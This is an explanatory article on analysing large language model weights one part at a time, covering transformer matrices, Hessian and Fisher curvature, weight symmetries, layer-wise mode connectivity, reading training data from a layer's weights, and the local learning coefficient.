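# Analysing the weights of large language models one part at a time

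## Why the weights of a language model are studied in parts

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations that use the same set of numbers for every input. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. They are set during training and don't change afterwards, so whatever the model has learned about grammar or geography must be stored somewhere in them. A mid-sized model has several billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion.

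Engineers do not choose a language model's weights, and printing them out would not explain them, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. Researchers begin with parts largely because of the model's size. The mathematics of how weights act together grows at least with the square of the number of weights, and researchers can carry it through for a piece of a model but not for the whole. They therefore hold most of the weights fixed and study one part, such as a layer, a matrix, or a direction that runs through many weights at once.

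### The weights of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much interpretability work describes them using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream at that position. The vector starts as the token's entry in the embedding matrix $W_E$. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

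Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that run side by side. A head has four matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the head computes, leaving out a constant scaling inside the softmax,

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)\big), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

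In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from $j$ and where in the residual stream it writes the result. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands.

The other half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.

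In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with about 67 million weights. It has four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 3,072 neurons per MLP and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Each layer has about 2.4 million weights in its attention matrices and 4.7 million in its MLP matrices, which makes 28 million over four layers. The other 39 million are in a single matrix used for both embedding and unembedding. The 7-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025) is a more ordinary size. It has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 attention heads per layer. Each head has 128 dimensions, so its four matrices hold about 2.1 million weights in total.

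Because layers only add to the residual stream, the output matrix of one layer can be multiplied by the input matrix of a later one. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights, and it describes the direct effect of the first layer on the second. The shortest such path, $W_U W_E$, goes directly from the current token to the prediction and tends to store simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The same linearity means that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and change the numbers in those matrices without changing the model's behaviour. The value of a single weight in one of these matrices therefore means very little on its own.

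### Weight space and curvature

Write all $D$ weights of a model as one long vector $\theta$. The model is then a single point in a space with $D$ dimensions, its weight space, and training moves the point. Over $N$ training examples, each a context $x_n$ with the token $y_n$ that really followed, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to the right tokens. Every point in weight space has a loss, so one can picture a landscape and ask how steeply it rises around the trained model. The Hessian answers that question. It is the $D \times D$ matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, and for a small change $\Delta$ to the weights

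$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

At a minimum, the gradient term vanishes and the Hessian term remains. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows, for a small three-layer network, how the layers divide the Hessian into blocks. The diagonal blocks hold second derivatives within a layer, and the off-diagonal blocks hold those between different layers.

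Two weights are enough to see what the off-diagonal entries do. Take a network with two layers of one weight each, whose output on the input 1 is $w_1 w_2$, and let the target be 1. With the loss $\tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2 - 1 \\ 2w_1w_2 - 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and at the solution $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ all four entries equal 1. Raising either weight by 0.1 costs 0.005 in loss. If the costs simply added up, changing both weights by 0.1 would cost 0.01 whichever way each one moved. In fact raising both costs 0.022, while raising one and lowering the other costs 0.00005, because the output barely moves from 1. An analyst who kept only the diagonal would be wrong by a factor of two in the first case and two hundred in the second. The landscape is steep along the direction $(1, 1)$ and flat along $(1, -1)$, and neither direction is a weight.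 That is why a part need not be a set of weights. It can also be a weight subspace, a set of directions that cut across them.

Curvature of the loss depends on what the right answers are. Often the more useful thing to know is how much the predictions themselves change, and for that researchers use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over next tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

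The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are identical, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the distributions. For example, the divergence of a 90/10 split between two tokens from an even split is 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the even split from the 90/10 split is 0.51 nats.

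For a small change to the weights the order stops mattering and the divergence takes a quadratic form, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, \theta)^\top\big].$$

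*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that the Fisher information differs from the Hessian in the targets it uses. The Hessian averages over the tokens that followed in the data, while the Fisher information averages over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so it needs no correct answers. It also can never be negative in any direction. If the output of the two-weight network is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix $F$ has the same diagonal as the Hessian $H$, and its off-diagonal entries are $w_1 w_2$. The two matrices are equal at the solution. At $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$, where the output is wrong, the off-diagonal entry is 3 in $H$ and 2 in $F$, and only $H$ has a direction of downward curvature.

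### Activations and weights

Most interpretability research has studied activations rather than weights. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on a particular input, such as the residual stream at the tenth layer on the last word of a sentence, so they change with every text. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) write in *Weights Read and Write Features* that activations represent information, while weights read, transform and write it, and that existing methods largely study the two separately.

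The simplest tool for studying activations is the probe, a small and usually linear model that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text is French, from the activations at one place in the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this limitation among the field's open problems.

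A feature is a direction in activation space, or a small subspace, that researchers take to represent one property. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so there cannot be one neuron per feature. For example, three features can be stored in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, with a value of one, projecting onto the first gives minus one half instead of zero. A network can tolerate such errors if few features are active at once. Transformers are under pressure to share dimensions in this way because the residual stream has to carry the results of many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

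Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network with a very wide hidden layer, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k ,$$

where each $d_k$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant offset and nearly all the coefficients $f_k(x)$ are zero on any one input. Like probes, as *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes, SAEs extract structure from activations.

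Ablation adds a causal test. The researcher removes a part, or replaces its output with zero or an average, then reruns the model and measures the increase in loss or the KL divergence from the original predictions. This works for both features in the activations and pieces of the weights.

Studying activations does not explain how a model turns one representation into the next. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account by the company behind the 67-million-weight study, says that SAEs decode the inputs and outputs of computations but not the computations themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues think that a researcher who has only a map of activations will find it hard to edit the weights with predictable results, or to predict what the model will do on text unlike the text used to make the map. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* also questions whether features found in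 activations are the ones the model's own computations use.

The weights of a language model determine what it would do on every possible input, but not which inputs occur. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to the next-token scores, the largest is to "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. The connection is large because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions and their directions overlap, and whenever it has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports something similar in a larger model. The tokens with the strongest weight connections to one feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but these were unrelated to when the feature was active. Another feature in an earlier layer activated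 it. Researchers therefore need activations on real text to tell which large weights matter.

Studying single weights, the smallest possible unit, does not help either, because superposition makes them unreadable in ordinary dense models, with rare exceptions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does find readable single weights, but in models trained with most of their weights forced to zero.

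### Why the whole is out of reach

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian of $(7 \times 10^9)^2 = 4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would fill about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that half would still fill about 100 million terabytes. The query matrix of one head in the 7-billion-weight Olmo model has only 524,288 weights, and its full Hessian would take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Size is also a problem for any account of how weights act in combination, because 7 billion weights form about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs and around $6 \times 10^{28}$ triples.

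Size is a constraint in published work at every scale. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) needed a Hessian to trace a model's errors to mislabelled training examples, but kept only the diagonal for handwritten digits and only the final layer for chest X-rays. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) compresses the matrix heavily and still plots one transformer block at a time, because a plot of the whole matrix would be illegible. Even for the tiny model with the "utions" connection, which has 2.9 million weights, writing out the direct connections between its tokens, positions and features produced about 331 million numbers.

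"Out of reach" needs one qualification. A researcher can multiply the full Hessian by a chosen vector $v$ without ever storing the matrix, by comparing the gradient at two nearby points:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did this for an OpenAI model of about 120 billion weights and estimated the overall spread of its curvatures. But no one can read the matrix entry by entry, because each product yields at most one column. On eight graphics processors, one product for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights took them 2.16 seconds. At that rate, computing all the columns would take about 41 years.

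So researchers strike a bargain. Let $\alpha$ be a change to the part under study and $\beta$ a change to all the other weights. The second-order change in loss splits into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^\top H_{\alpha\alpha}\,\alpha \;+\; \alpha^\top H_{\alpha\beta}\,\beta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta^\top H_{\beta\beta}\,\beta .$$

Holding the rest of the model fixed sets $\beta$ to zero, which leaves only the first term. That term is exact for changes to the part alone, and its matrix may be small enough to compute. The analysis then omits the middle term, which contains everything that depends on the part and the rest together. In the two-weight network, the middle term accounted for the difference between 0.022 and 0.00005.

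How much the middle term matters in a real model is in dispute. Granziol and Juarev drew random directions in weight space, computed $Hv$ in full, and compared each layer's part of the result with what that layer gives when the direction is set to zero in every other layer. On the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, the average error was 94 percent of the full result, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The match is poor, but the test is severe because a random direction moves all 28 layers at once, adding 27 cross-layer terms to each within-layer term. On a 1.3-billion-weight coding model, the similarity fell to 0.004, which they attributed to strong coupling between layers. Numerical noise could also produce that figure. The within-layer term is part of the full result, so the two would be unrelated only if the other layers cancelled it almost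 exactly.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) collects theoretical results that give some grounds for more optimism. With the usual loss, some of the coupling terms in the off-diagonal blocks carry a factor $p(1-p)$ that shrinks as predictions become confident. At random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks also shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs. But these results concern networks with at most one hidden layer, and a transformer has dozens.

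Ablation involves the same trade-off. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose parameter decomposition method splits the weights into learned pieces, describe two components that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both at once changes nothing, but removing either one changes the prediction, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will mark both as necessary.

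## Choosing where to divide the network

There are many ways to separate the part under study from the weights held fixed. Some follow the model's design, such as isolating a layer, an MLP, an attention head or a single matrix. Others are based on data. A researcher might pick a few directions of the residual stream and study only the weights that act on them, or look for the weights that matter when the model reads computer code.

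The best place to divide the network depends mostly on the question. A whole layer suits questions about depth, such as how far into the network a piece of information first appears. A head suits questions about how information moves between positions, and an MLP suits questions about what the model adds at a single position. A single matrix is convenient for compression and linear algebra, though it usually carries out only half of an operation. Weight subspaces suit questions about one property, such as how a layer handles French text. Restricting the inputs instead of the weights shows what a part has specialised in.

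The table gives sizes for a model with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads of 128 dimensions per layer and 16,384 neurons per MLP. Measuring curvature needs text for every part, so the fourth column lists only the data needed to pick out the part.

| Part | Weights | Full Hessian | Data needed to pick it out | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 201 million | 162 petabytes | none | other layers that build on it or compensate for it |
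| One MLP | 134 million | 72 petabytes | none | the attention that supplies its input |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16.8 million | 1.1 petabytes | none | trade-offs with the matrices next to it |
| One head | 2.1 million | 17.6 terabytes | none | computations spread over several heads |
| 16 input directions of the matrix | 65,536 | 17 gigabytes | activations | what the matrix does with other directions |
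| 16 input and 16 output directions | 256 | 0.26 megabytes | activations | the same, and effects on other outputs |
| Any of these on one kind of input | unchanged | unchanged | a sample of that kind | behaviour on other text |

### Restricting the weights

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights, $D$ of them in all, and suppose that the part has $m$ weights. Restricting the model to that part means looking only at the points

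$$\theta(u) = \theta^* + E u ,$$

where $u$ is a list of $m$ changes and $E$ is a $D \times m$ matrix that places each change at the right coordinate. For an architectural part, every column of $E$ has a single 1, in the row that belongs to one of the part's weights, and zeros everywhere else. Setting $u = 0$ gives back the original model. By the chain rule the restricted loss has gradient $E^\top \nabla L$ and Hessian $E^\top H E$, which is the block $H_{\alpha\alpha}$ from the split into a part and the rest.

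For a weight subspace, each column of $E$ is a direction that combines several weights. In the two-weight network at its solution, $E = (1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ gives a curvature of 2, and $E = (1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$ gives a curvature of 0.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, express the same restriction by writing the weight space as a product $U \times V$, where $V$ holds the weights of one head and $U$ holds all the others at their trained values. They can also replace the training distribution with another distribution $q'$, such as code from GitHub, and study the loss $L_{q'}(\theta^* + Eu)$. Analysing "the weights used on one kind of input" means precisely this, measuring the same weights on different text. A model trained on everything is seldom at a minimum for code alone, so the gradient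 term in the expansion of the loss comes back. The KL divergence from the model's own predictions avoids this, since it is zero at $\theta^*$ on any text.

Directions in activation space give a weight subspace as follows. Take a matrix $W$ that turns an input of $d_{in}$ dimensions into an output of $d_{out}$ dimensions, and $k$ input directions of interest (probes and detected features, the subject of a later section, are two ways of finding them). Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for those directions, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles. Then $QQ^\top$ projects any input onto the chosen directions, and

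$$W = \underbrace{W QQ^\top}_{\text{acts on the chosen directions}} + \underbrace{W(I - QQ^\top)}_{\text{acts on everything else}} .$$

A matrix with four weights and the single direction $(1,1)$ shows the split:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece alone turns the input $(1,1)$ into $(4,2)$, and only the second piece acts on the input $(1,-1)$. Each nonzero weight contributes to both pieces, and the zero is the sum of a 1 and a $-1$. Inspecting the original matrix entry by entry would not reveal the division.

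To vary only the first piece, the researcher replaces $W$ with $W + AQ^\top$, where $A$ is any $d_{out} \times k$ matrix. The weight subspace therefore has $d_{out} \times k$ dimensions. Stacking the columns of $A$ into one long vector $u$ gives the earlier formula with $E = Q \otimes I$, the matrix formed by replacing each entry of $Q$ with that entry times the identity matrix.

The same method works on the output side, where the columns of $Q$ are directions in the output space. The split is then $W = QQ^\top W + (I - QQ^\top)W$, and the permitted changes are $W + QB$, with $B$ any $k \times d_{in}$ matrix. Input directions suit the matrices that read from the residual stream, and output directions suit those that write to it. A researcher can also use both by adding $Q_{out}\, C\, Q_{in}^\top$ to $W$, so that only the $k \times k$ entries of $C$ can vary.

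Using fewer directions saves a lot of memory because the Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such as the query matrices of all 32 heads stacked together, has 16.8 million weights. Its Hessian has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or about 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only 16 input directions leaves 65,536 weights and a Hessian of 17 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large graphics processor. Keeping 16 directions on both sides leaves 256 weights and a Hessian of a quarter of a megabyte.

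Computing time also falls, but only in proportion to the number of weights, because each column of the Hessian takes one Hessian–vector product. Granziol and Juarev measured 2.16 seconds per product on a 0.6-billion-weight model. At that speed, 16.8 million columns would take about 14 months, 65,536 would take 39 hours and 256 would take nine minutes. A model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream is usually several times larger than theirs, so the real times would be longer. Approximations such as K-FAC reduce the computation in a different way and keep the whole matrix.

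The split is algebraically exact, but its meaning depends on the directions chosen. Under superposition, if a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a chosen direction, 30 percent of its length passes through the piece meant for something else. Even a principled way of choosing directions can fail. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, rotated each layer's activations to drop directions that do not affect later computation and to make the interactions between neighbouring layers sparse. The new directions gave interpretable circuits on two toy models. On GPT-2 small, the interactions were no sparser than with ordinary principal components, and the researchers found no interpretable features.

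### Symmetry and scale

Some divisions cut through pairs of matrices that only have meaning together. An attention head applies its output matrix to the result of its value matrix with nothing nonlinear in between. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $M$, and replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$. Because

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V ,$$

the head computes exactly what it did before, even if every entry of both matrices has changed. In the original transformer design the query and key matrices have the same freedom, as the attention scores depend only on $W_Q^\top W_K$. (Papers that write token vectors as rows call these products $W_V W_O$ and $W_Q W_K^\top$.)

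Some properties of $W_V$ are meaningful even when it is analysed alone. The matrix $M$ mixes the rows of $W_V$ without changing the subspace they span, so the set of residual-stream directions that the head reads from is a real property of the head. The singular values of $W_V$ are not, because a suitable $M$ makes them all equal to one. For most purposes, the products are safer units to analyse than the single matrices.

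Modern models complicate the query and key side. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out which changes to the weights leave attention unchanged when the model uses rotary position encoding, as most recent language models do. This encoding rotates pairs of query and key dimensions by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

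$$x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{m-n} W_K\, x_n ,$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance. The fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token. If a query and a key both point along the first of those two dimensions, with length one, their score is 1 at distance zero and $-0.99$ at a distance of three tokens. So $W_Q^\top W_K$ by itself gives only the score of a token attending to itself, and the proper unit is the two matrices together with the rotation between them.

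The rotation also removes most of the freedom to change the query and key matrices without changing the scores. Tran and colleagues prove that, for all but exceptional weights, the only changes that preserve the scores are turning and rescaling each pair of dimensions. This leaves 128 free numbers for a head of 128 dimensions, compared with 16,384 without the rotation. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates weights to reduce the error from rounding them to a few bits, uses the value–output freedom and ignores the query–key freedom as too small to help.

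Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Changing the shared value matrix affects every head in the group, so each head's output matrix must also change to keep the layer's output the same. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that such a layer has one free pair of invertible matrices per group, not one per head. In these models, the group is the smallest set of matrices that one can re-express without changing the others.

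MLPs have much less of this freedom, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and mixing the neurons would change the result. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that take a transformer's weights as input, lists the symmetries of the whole transformer block by block, and reordering is the only one it lists for the MLP's neurons. A single neuron is therefore a well-defined unit, whether or not it can be interpreted, unlike one of the 128 internal dimensions of a value matrix.

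Symmetry also affects curvature. The two-weight network computes $w_1 w_2$, so the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output. Their Hessians, for the same loss as before, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature along the first weight has dropped by a factor of 100, the curvature along the second has risen by the same factor, and the largest curvature has gone from 2 to about 100. A researcher comparing the two weights would conclude that the second matters ten thousand times more than the first, although they differ only in scale.

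da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, point out that rescaling can give Hessian-based measures any value while the network's function stays the same. Earlier corrections compared each change with the size of the weight it affects. This deals with rescaling single weights but not with a full matrix $M$, which can mix them as well. In an attention layer whose heads are as wide as its input, the two free matrices make half of the weights redundant. For a 128-dimensional head in a 4,096-dimensional stream the share is only 1.6 percent, by the same count, but those directions are enough to distort a trace or a largest eigenvalue. The remedy that da Silva and colleagues propose is to measure sharpness only along changes that alter the function. On image and text transformers, their measure correlated with how well a model generalises more strongly than any earlier one they knew of.

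The problem is easy to miss when only one matrix is analysed at a time. When both matrices can change, the 16,384 directions that correspond to $M$ are flat. When $W_O is held fixed, changing $W_V$ along them does change the output, so the value matrix looks more tightly constrained than the head is. The same effect occurs in the two-weight network, where the direction $(1,-1)$ is flat even though each weight on its own has a curvature of 1.

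### Averaging one layer of two networks

Studying a layer alone would be pointless if its weights made sense only in combination with all the others. One test is to take two networks of the same design, trained separately, and average their weights. Researchers say that the networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them in weight space. The obstacle, when there is one, is the barrier

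$$B = \max_{0 \le a \le 1} L\big(a\theta_1 + (1-a)\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big).$$

In *Layer-Wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) defined a version of linear mode connectivity for one layer at a time. They mixed two networks' weights at a single layer and kept the first network's weights everywhere else. They were interested in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model and a server averages the results, so they mostly measured the loss at the halfway point.

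They trained pairs of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the end of training, averaging all the weights raised the loss by about 2.3, roughly the loss from guessing at random among ten classes. Averaging any single layer raised it by at most 0.2. The result held when the two networks saw the data in a different order, started from different random weights, or trained on different data.

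Adding layers to the average one by one showed where the barrier came from. Averaging the first five layers produced a barrier of 0.2, and averaging the first seven produced one of 1.4. Averaging the last four layers produced a barrier of 0.2, and averaging the last six produced one of 1.2. The barrier comes mostly from layers in the middle of the network, but no single layer produces it alone. This is the coupling between parts that restriction leaves out, measured over a long distance in weight space instead of a small step.

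Adilova and colleagues offer a partial explanation from networks with no nonlinear functions. The output of such a network is a product of matrices, so it is linear in any one of them while the others stay fixed. The squared error is then a convex quadratic along the line from one model's version of a layer to the other's. A convex curve never rises above the straight line joining its ends, so the error cannot peak in the middle. It can still be high at the far end, where the network is a hybrid with one whole layer taken from the other model.

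Averaging only one weight can give a lower or higher loss than averaging both, depending on which weight is averaged. For example, with the loss $(1 - w_1w_2)^2$, the points $(0.5, 2)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ both have zero loss and compute the same function. Averaging both weights gives a loss of 0.32. Starting from $(0.5, 2)$, averaging only the second weight gives 0.14, while averaging only the first gives 2.25.

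Real transformers show the same unevenness. Adilova and colleagues compared two vision transformers trained with different learning rates and data augmentation. Averaging the two models' first-layer matrices for queries, keys and values halfway gave a loss of 0.7, and fully transplanting the matrix gave a loss of 3.9. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. In a 12-layer GPT-like model trained on Wikipedia text, most single layers had no barrier. The exception was the last layer when it shared its weights with the first, as in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Its barrier was then as large as the whole network's. Small models from the Pythia family don't share these weights but still had a significant barrier at the last layer.

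*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) builds on the layer-wise result by moving one network gradually towards another, layer by layer from the input onwards, and retraining briefly after each step. For ResNet18, the training loss never exceeded 0.006 along the resulting path. Moving all the layers at once worked for a very simple network but failed for ResNet18. The experiments cover only small image models, and the loss on test images sometimes rose along the way. Because the network keeps training as it moves, the path is weaker evidence of how independent a layer is than a plain average would be.

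To test attention layers with the symmetries removed, Tran and colleagues reset the first attention layer of a trained model to random weights and retrained only that layer, repeating this with different random seeds. Before averaging two of the resulting layers, they matched up the heads and then found the matrices $M$ that brought each pair of heads closest together. On small image and text classifiers, matching the heads alone left about 60 to 90 percent of the loss barrier, and applying the matrices as well reduced it to about 10 percent. Most of the barrier between the trained layers therefore came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

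After this alignment, the low-loss line appeared reliably for a single attention layer and for all attention layers together, including in GPT-2 and Llama models. When they reset the entire model, the line appeared only on small datasets, and no matching they tried produced it on large ones such as WikiText-103. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports low-loss lines when researchers replace the MLP in the first, last or every layer of a pretrained transformer with a set of alternative MLPs called experts. However, failing to find a line is weak evidence that none exists, because a better alignment might reveal one, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

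### Reading a model's training data from one layer

Averaging shows whether a layer can move without harm, but not whether its weights contain anything readable. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier called ProbeX to predict what data a model had learned from, using the weights of one layer. They wanted to help people search public repositories, which hold over a million models, most of them undocumented.

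The classifier takes a weight matrix $X$ and multiplies it by a set of learned test vectors $u_l$. (Horwitz and colleagues call these vectors probes, but they are inputs to a matrix and not classifiers trained on activations.) It compresses each result with a shared matrix $V$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds everything up:

$$y = T \sum_l M_l\, \sigma\big(V^\top X^\top u_l\big).$$

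Here $M_l$ and $T$ are small learned matrices and $y$ holds the predictions. Using a linear classifier instead of ProbeX, with one coefficient per weight for each prediction, took 59 to 105 million parameters for image classifiers. ProbeX used 2.3 million, and training it on one layer took under ten minutes on a small GPU.

The main test of ProbeX used 4,000 image classifiers fine-tuned from four pretrained models. Each classifier was fine-tuned on a random 50 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection, and ProbeX had to predict, for each class, whether the classifier had trained on it. Guessing would be right half the time.

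| Starting model | Simple statistics of the weights | Linear classifier | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.631 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| DINO | 0.511 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| MAE | 0.502 | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.522 | 0.663 | 0.885 |

They also fine-tuned 10,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on five to ten pictures of one kind of object. ProbeX learned to map a copy's weights to a text description, so it could name objects that had not appeared in its own training. It chose correctly 89.8 percent of the time among 30 new categories and 50.5 percent of the time among 150, where guessing would be correct less than one percent of the time.

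These results rely on families of related models. In a smaller experiment, Horwitz and colleagues trained 500 networks from one shared starting point and another 500 from separate random ones. A linear classifier applied to one layer had an accuracy of 0.844 on the first group and 0.502, no better than chance, on the second. The shared starting point was a network trained for only one epoch, on classes not used in the test. Adding models from other families to the training set lowered the accuracy on the original family from 0.844 to between 0.69 and 0.75. Symmetry is a likely reason, since networks with a common ancestor begin with the same ordering of neurons and the same internal coordinates, though the starting weights also differ between families. Each new family needs its own classifier, trained on labelled models from that family.

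The choice of layer also mattered. Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX on every layer separately and kept the one that did best on validation models, so the published scores are for the most informative layer, not a typical one. According to the supplement to *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, the best layer differed between the MAE and supervised models, which have the same architecture. In the Stable Diffusion experiment with 30 new categories, the best layer was a query matrix. An attention output matrix scored 0.920 on categories that ProbeX had trained on but only 0.641 on new ones.

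Horwitz and colleagues did not test ProbeX on language models. ProbeX also detects something narrower than an interpretability researcher usually wants, since it finds the trace that fine-tuning leaves in a layer but not how the layer uses that trace. Even so, it makes its prediction without running any text or images through the model or using the other layers.

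## Measuring how tightly the data constrain one head or layer

An attention head may have two million weights, but the training data do not determine each one separately. Some changes to the head sharply alter the model's predictions, while others barely affect them. Researchers can measure how tightly the data constrain the weights of a chosen part. One measure is the part's Hessian, but rescaling the weights changes its entries. It also doesn't distinguish directions in which the loss never rises from those in which it rises very slowly at first. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids both problems in theory. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

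### The volume of good settings

Let $K(u)$ be the rise in loss when the weights change by $u$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all small changes for which $K(u) < \varepsilon$. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Some models need an extra factor, a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which leaves the exponent as it is.

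A single weight $u$ shows how the exponent behaves. If $K = u^2$, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the allowed interval for $u$ from $[-0.1, 0.1]$ to $[-0.01, 0.01]$. The interval shrinks by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If $K = u^4$, the same cut shrinks the interval by a factor of only about 3.2, the fourth root of 100, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If the loss does not depend on $u$ at all, the interval keeps its length and $\lambda = 0$. A part with $d$ weights that all behave like the first case has an LLC of $d/2$, and every free or nearly free direction lowers that number. Wang and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large.

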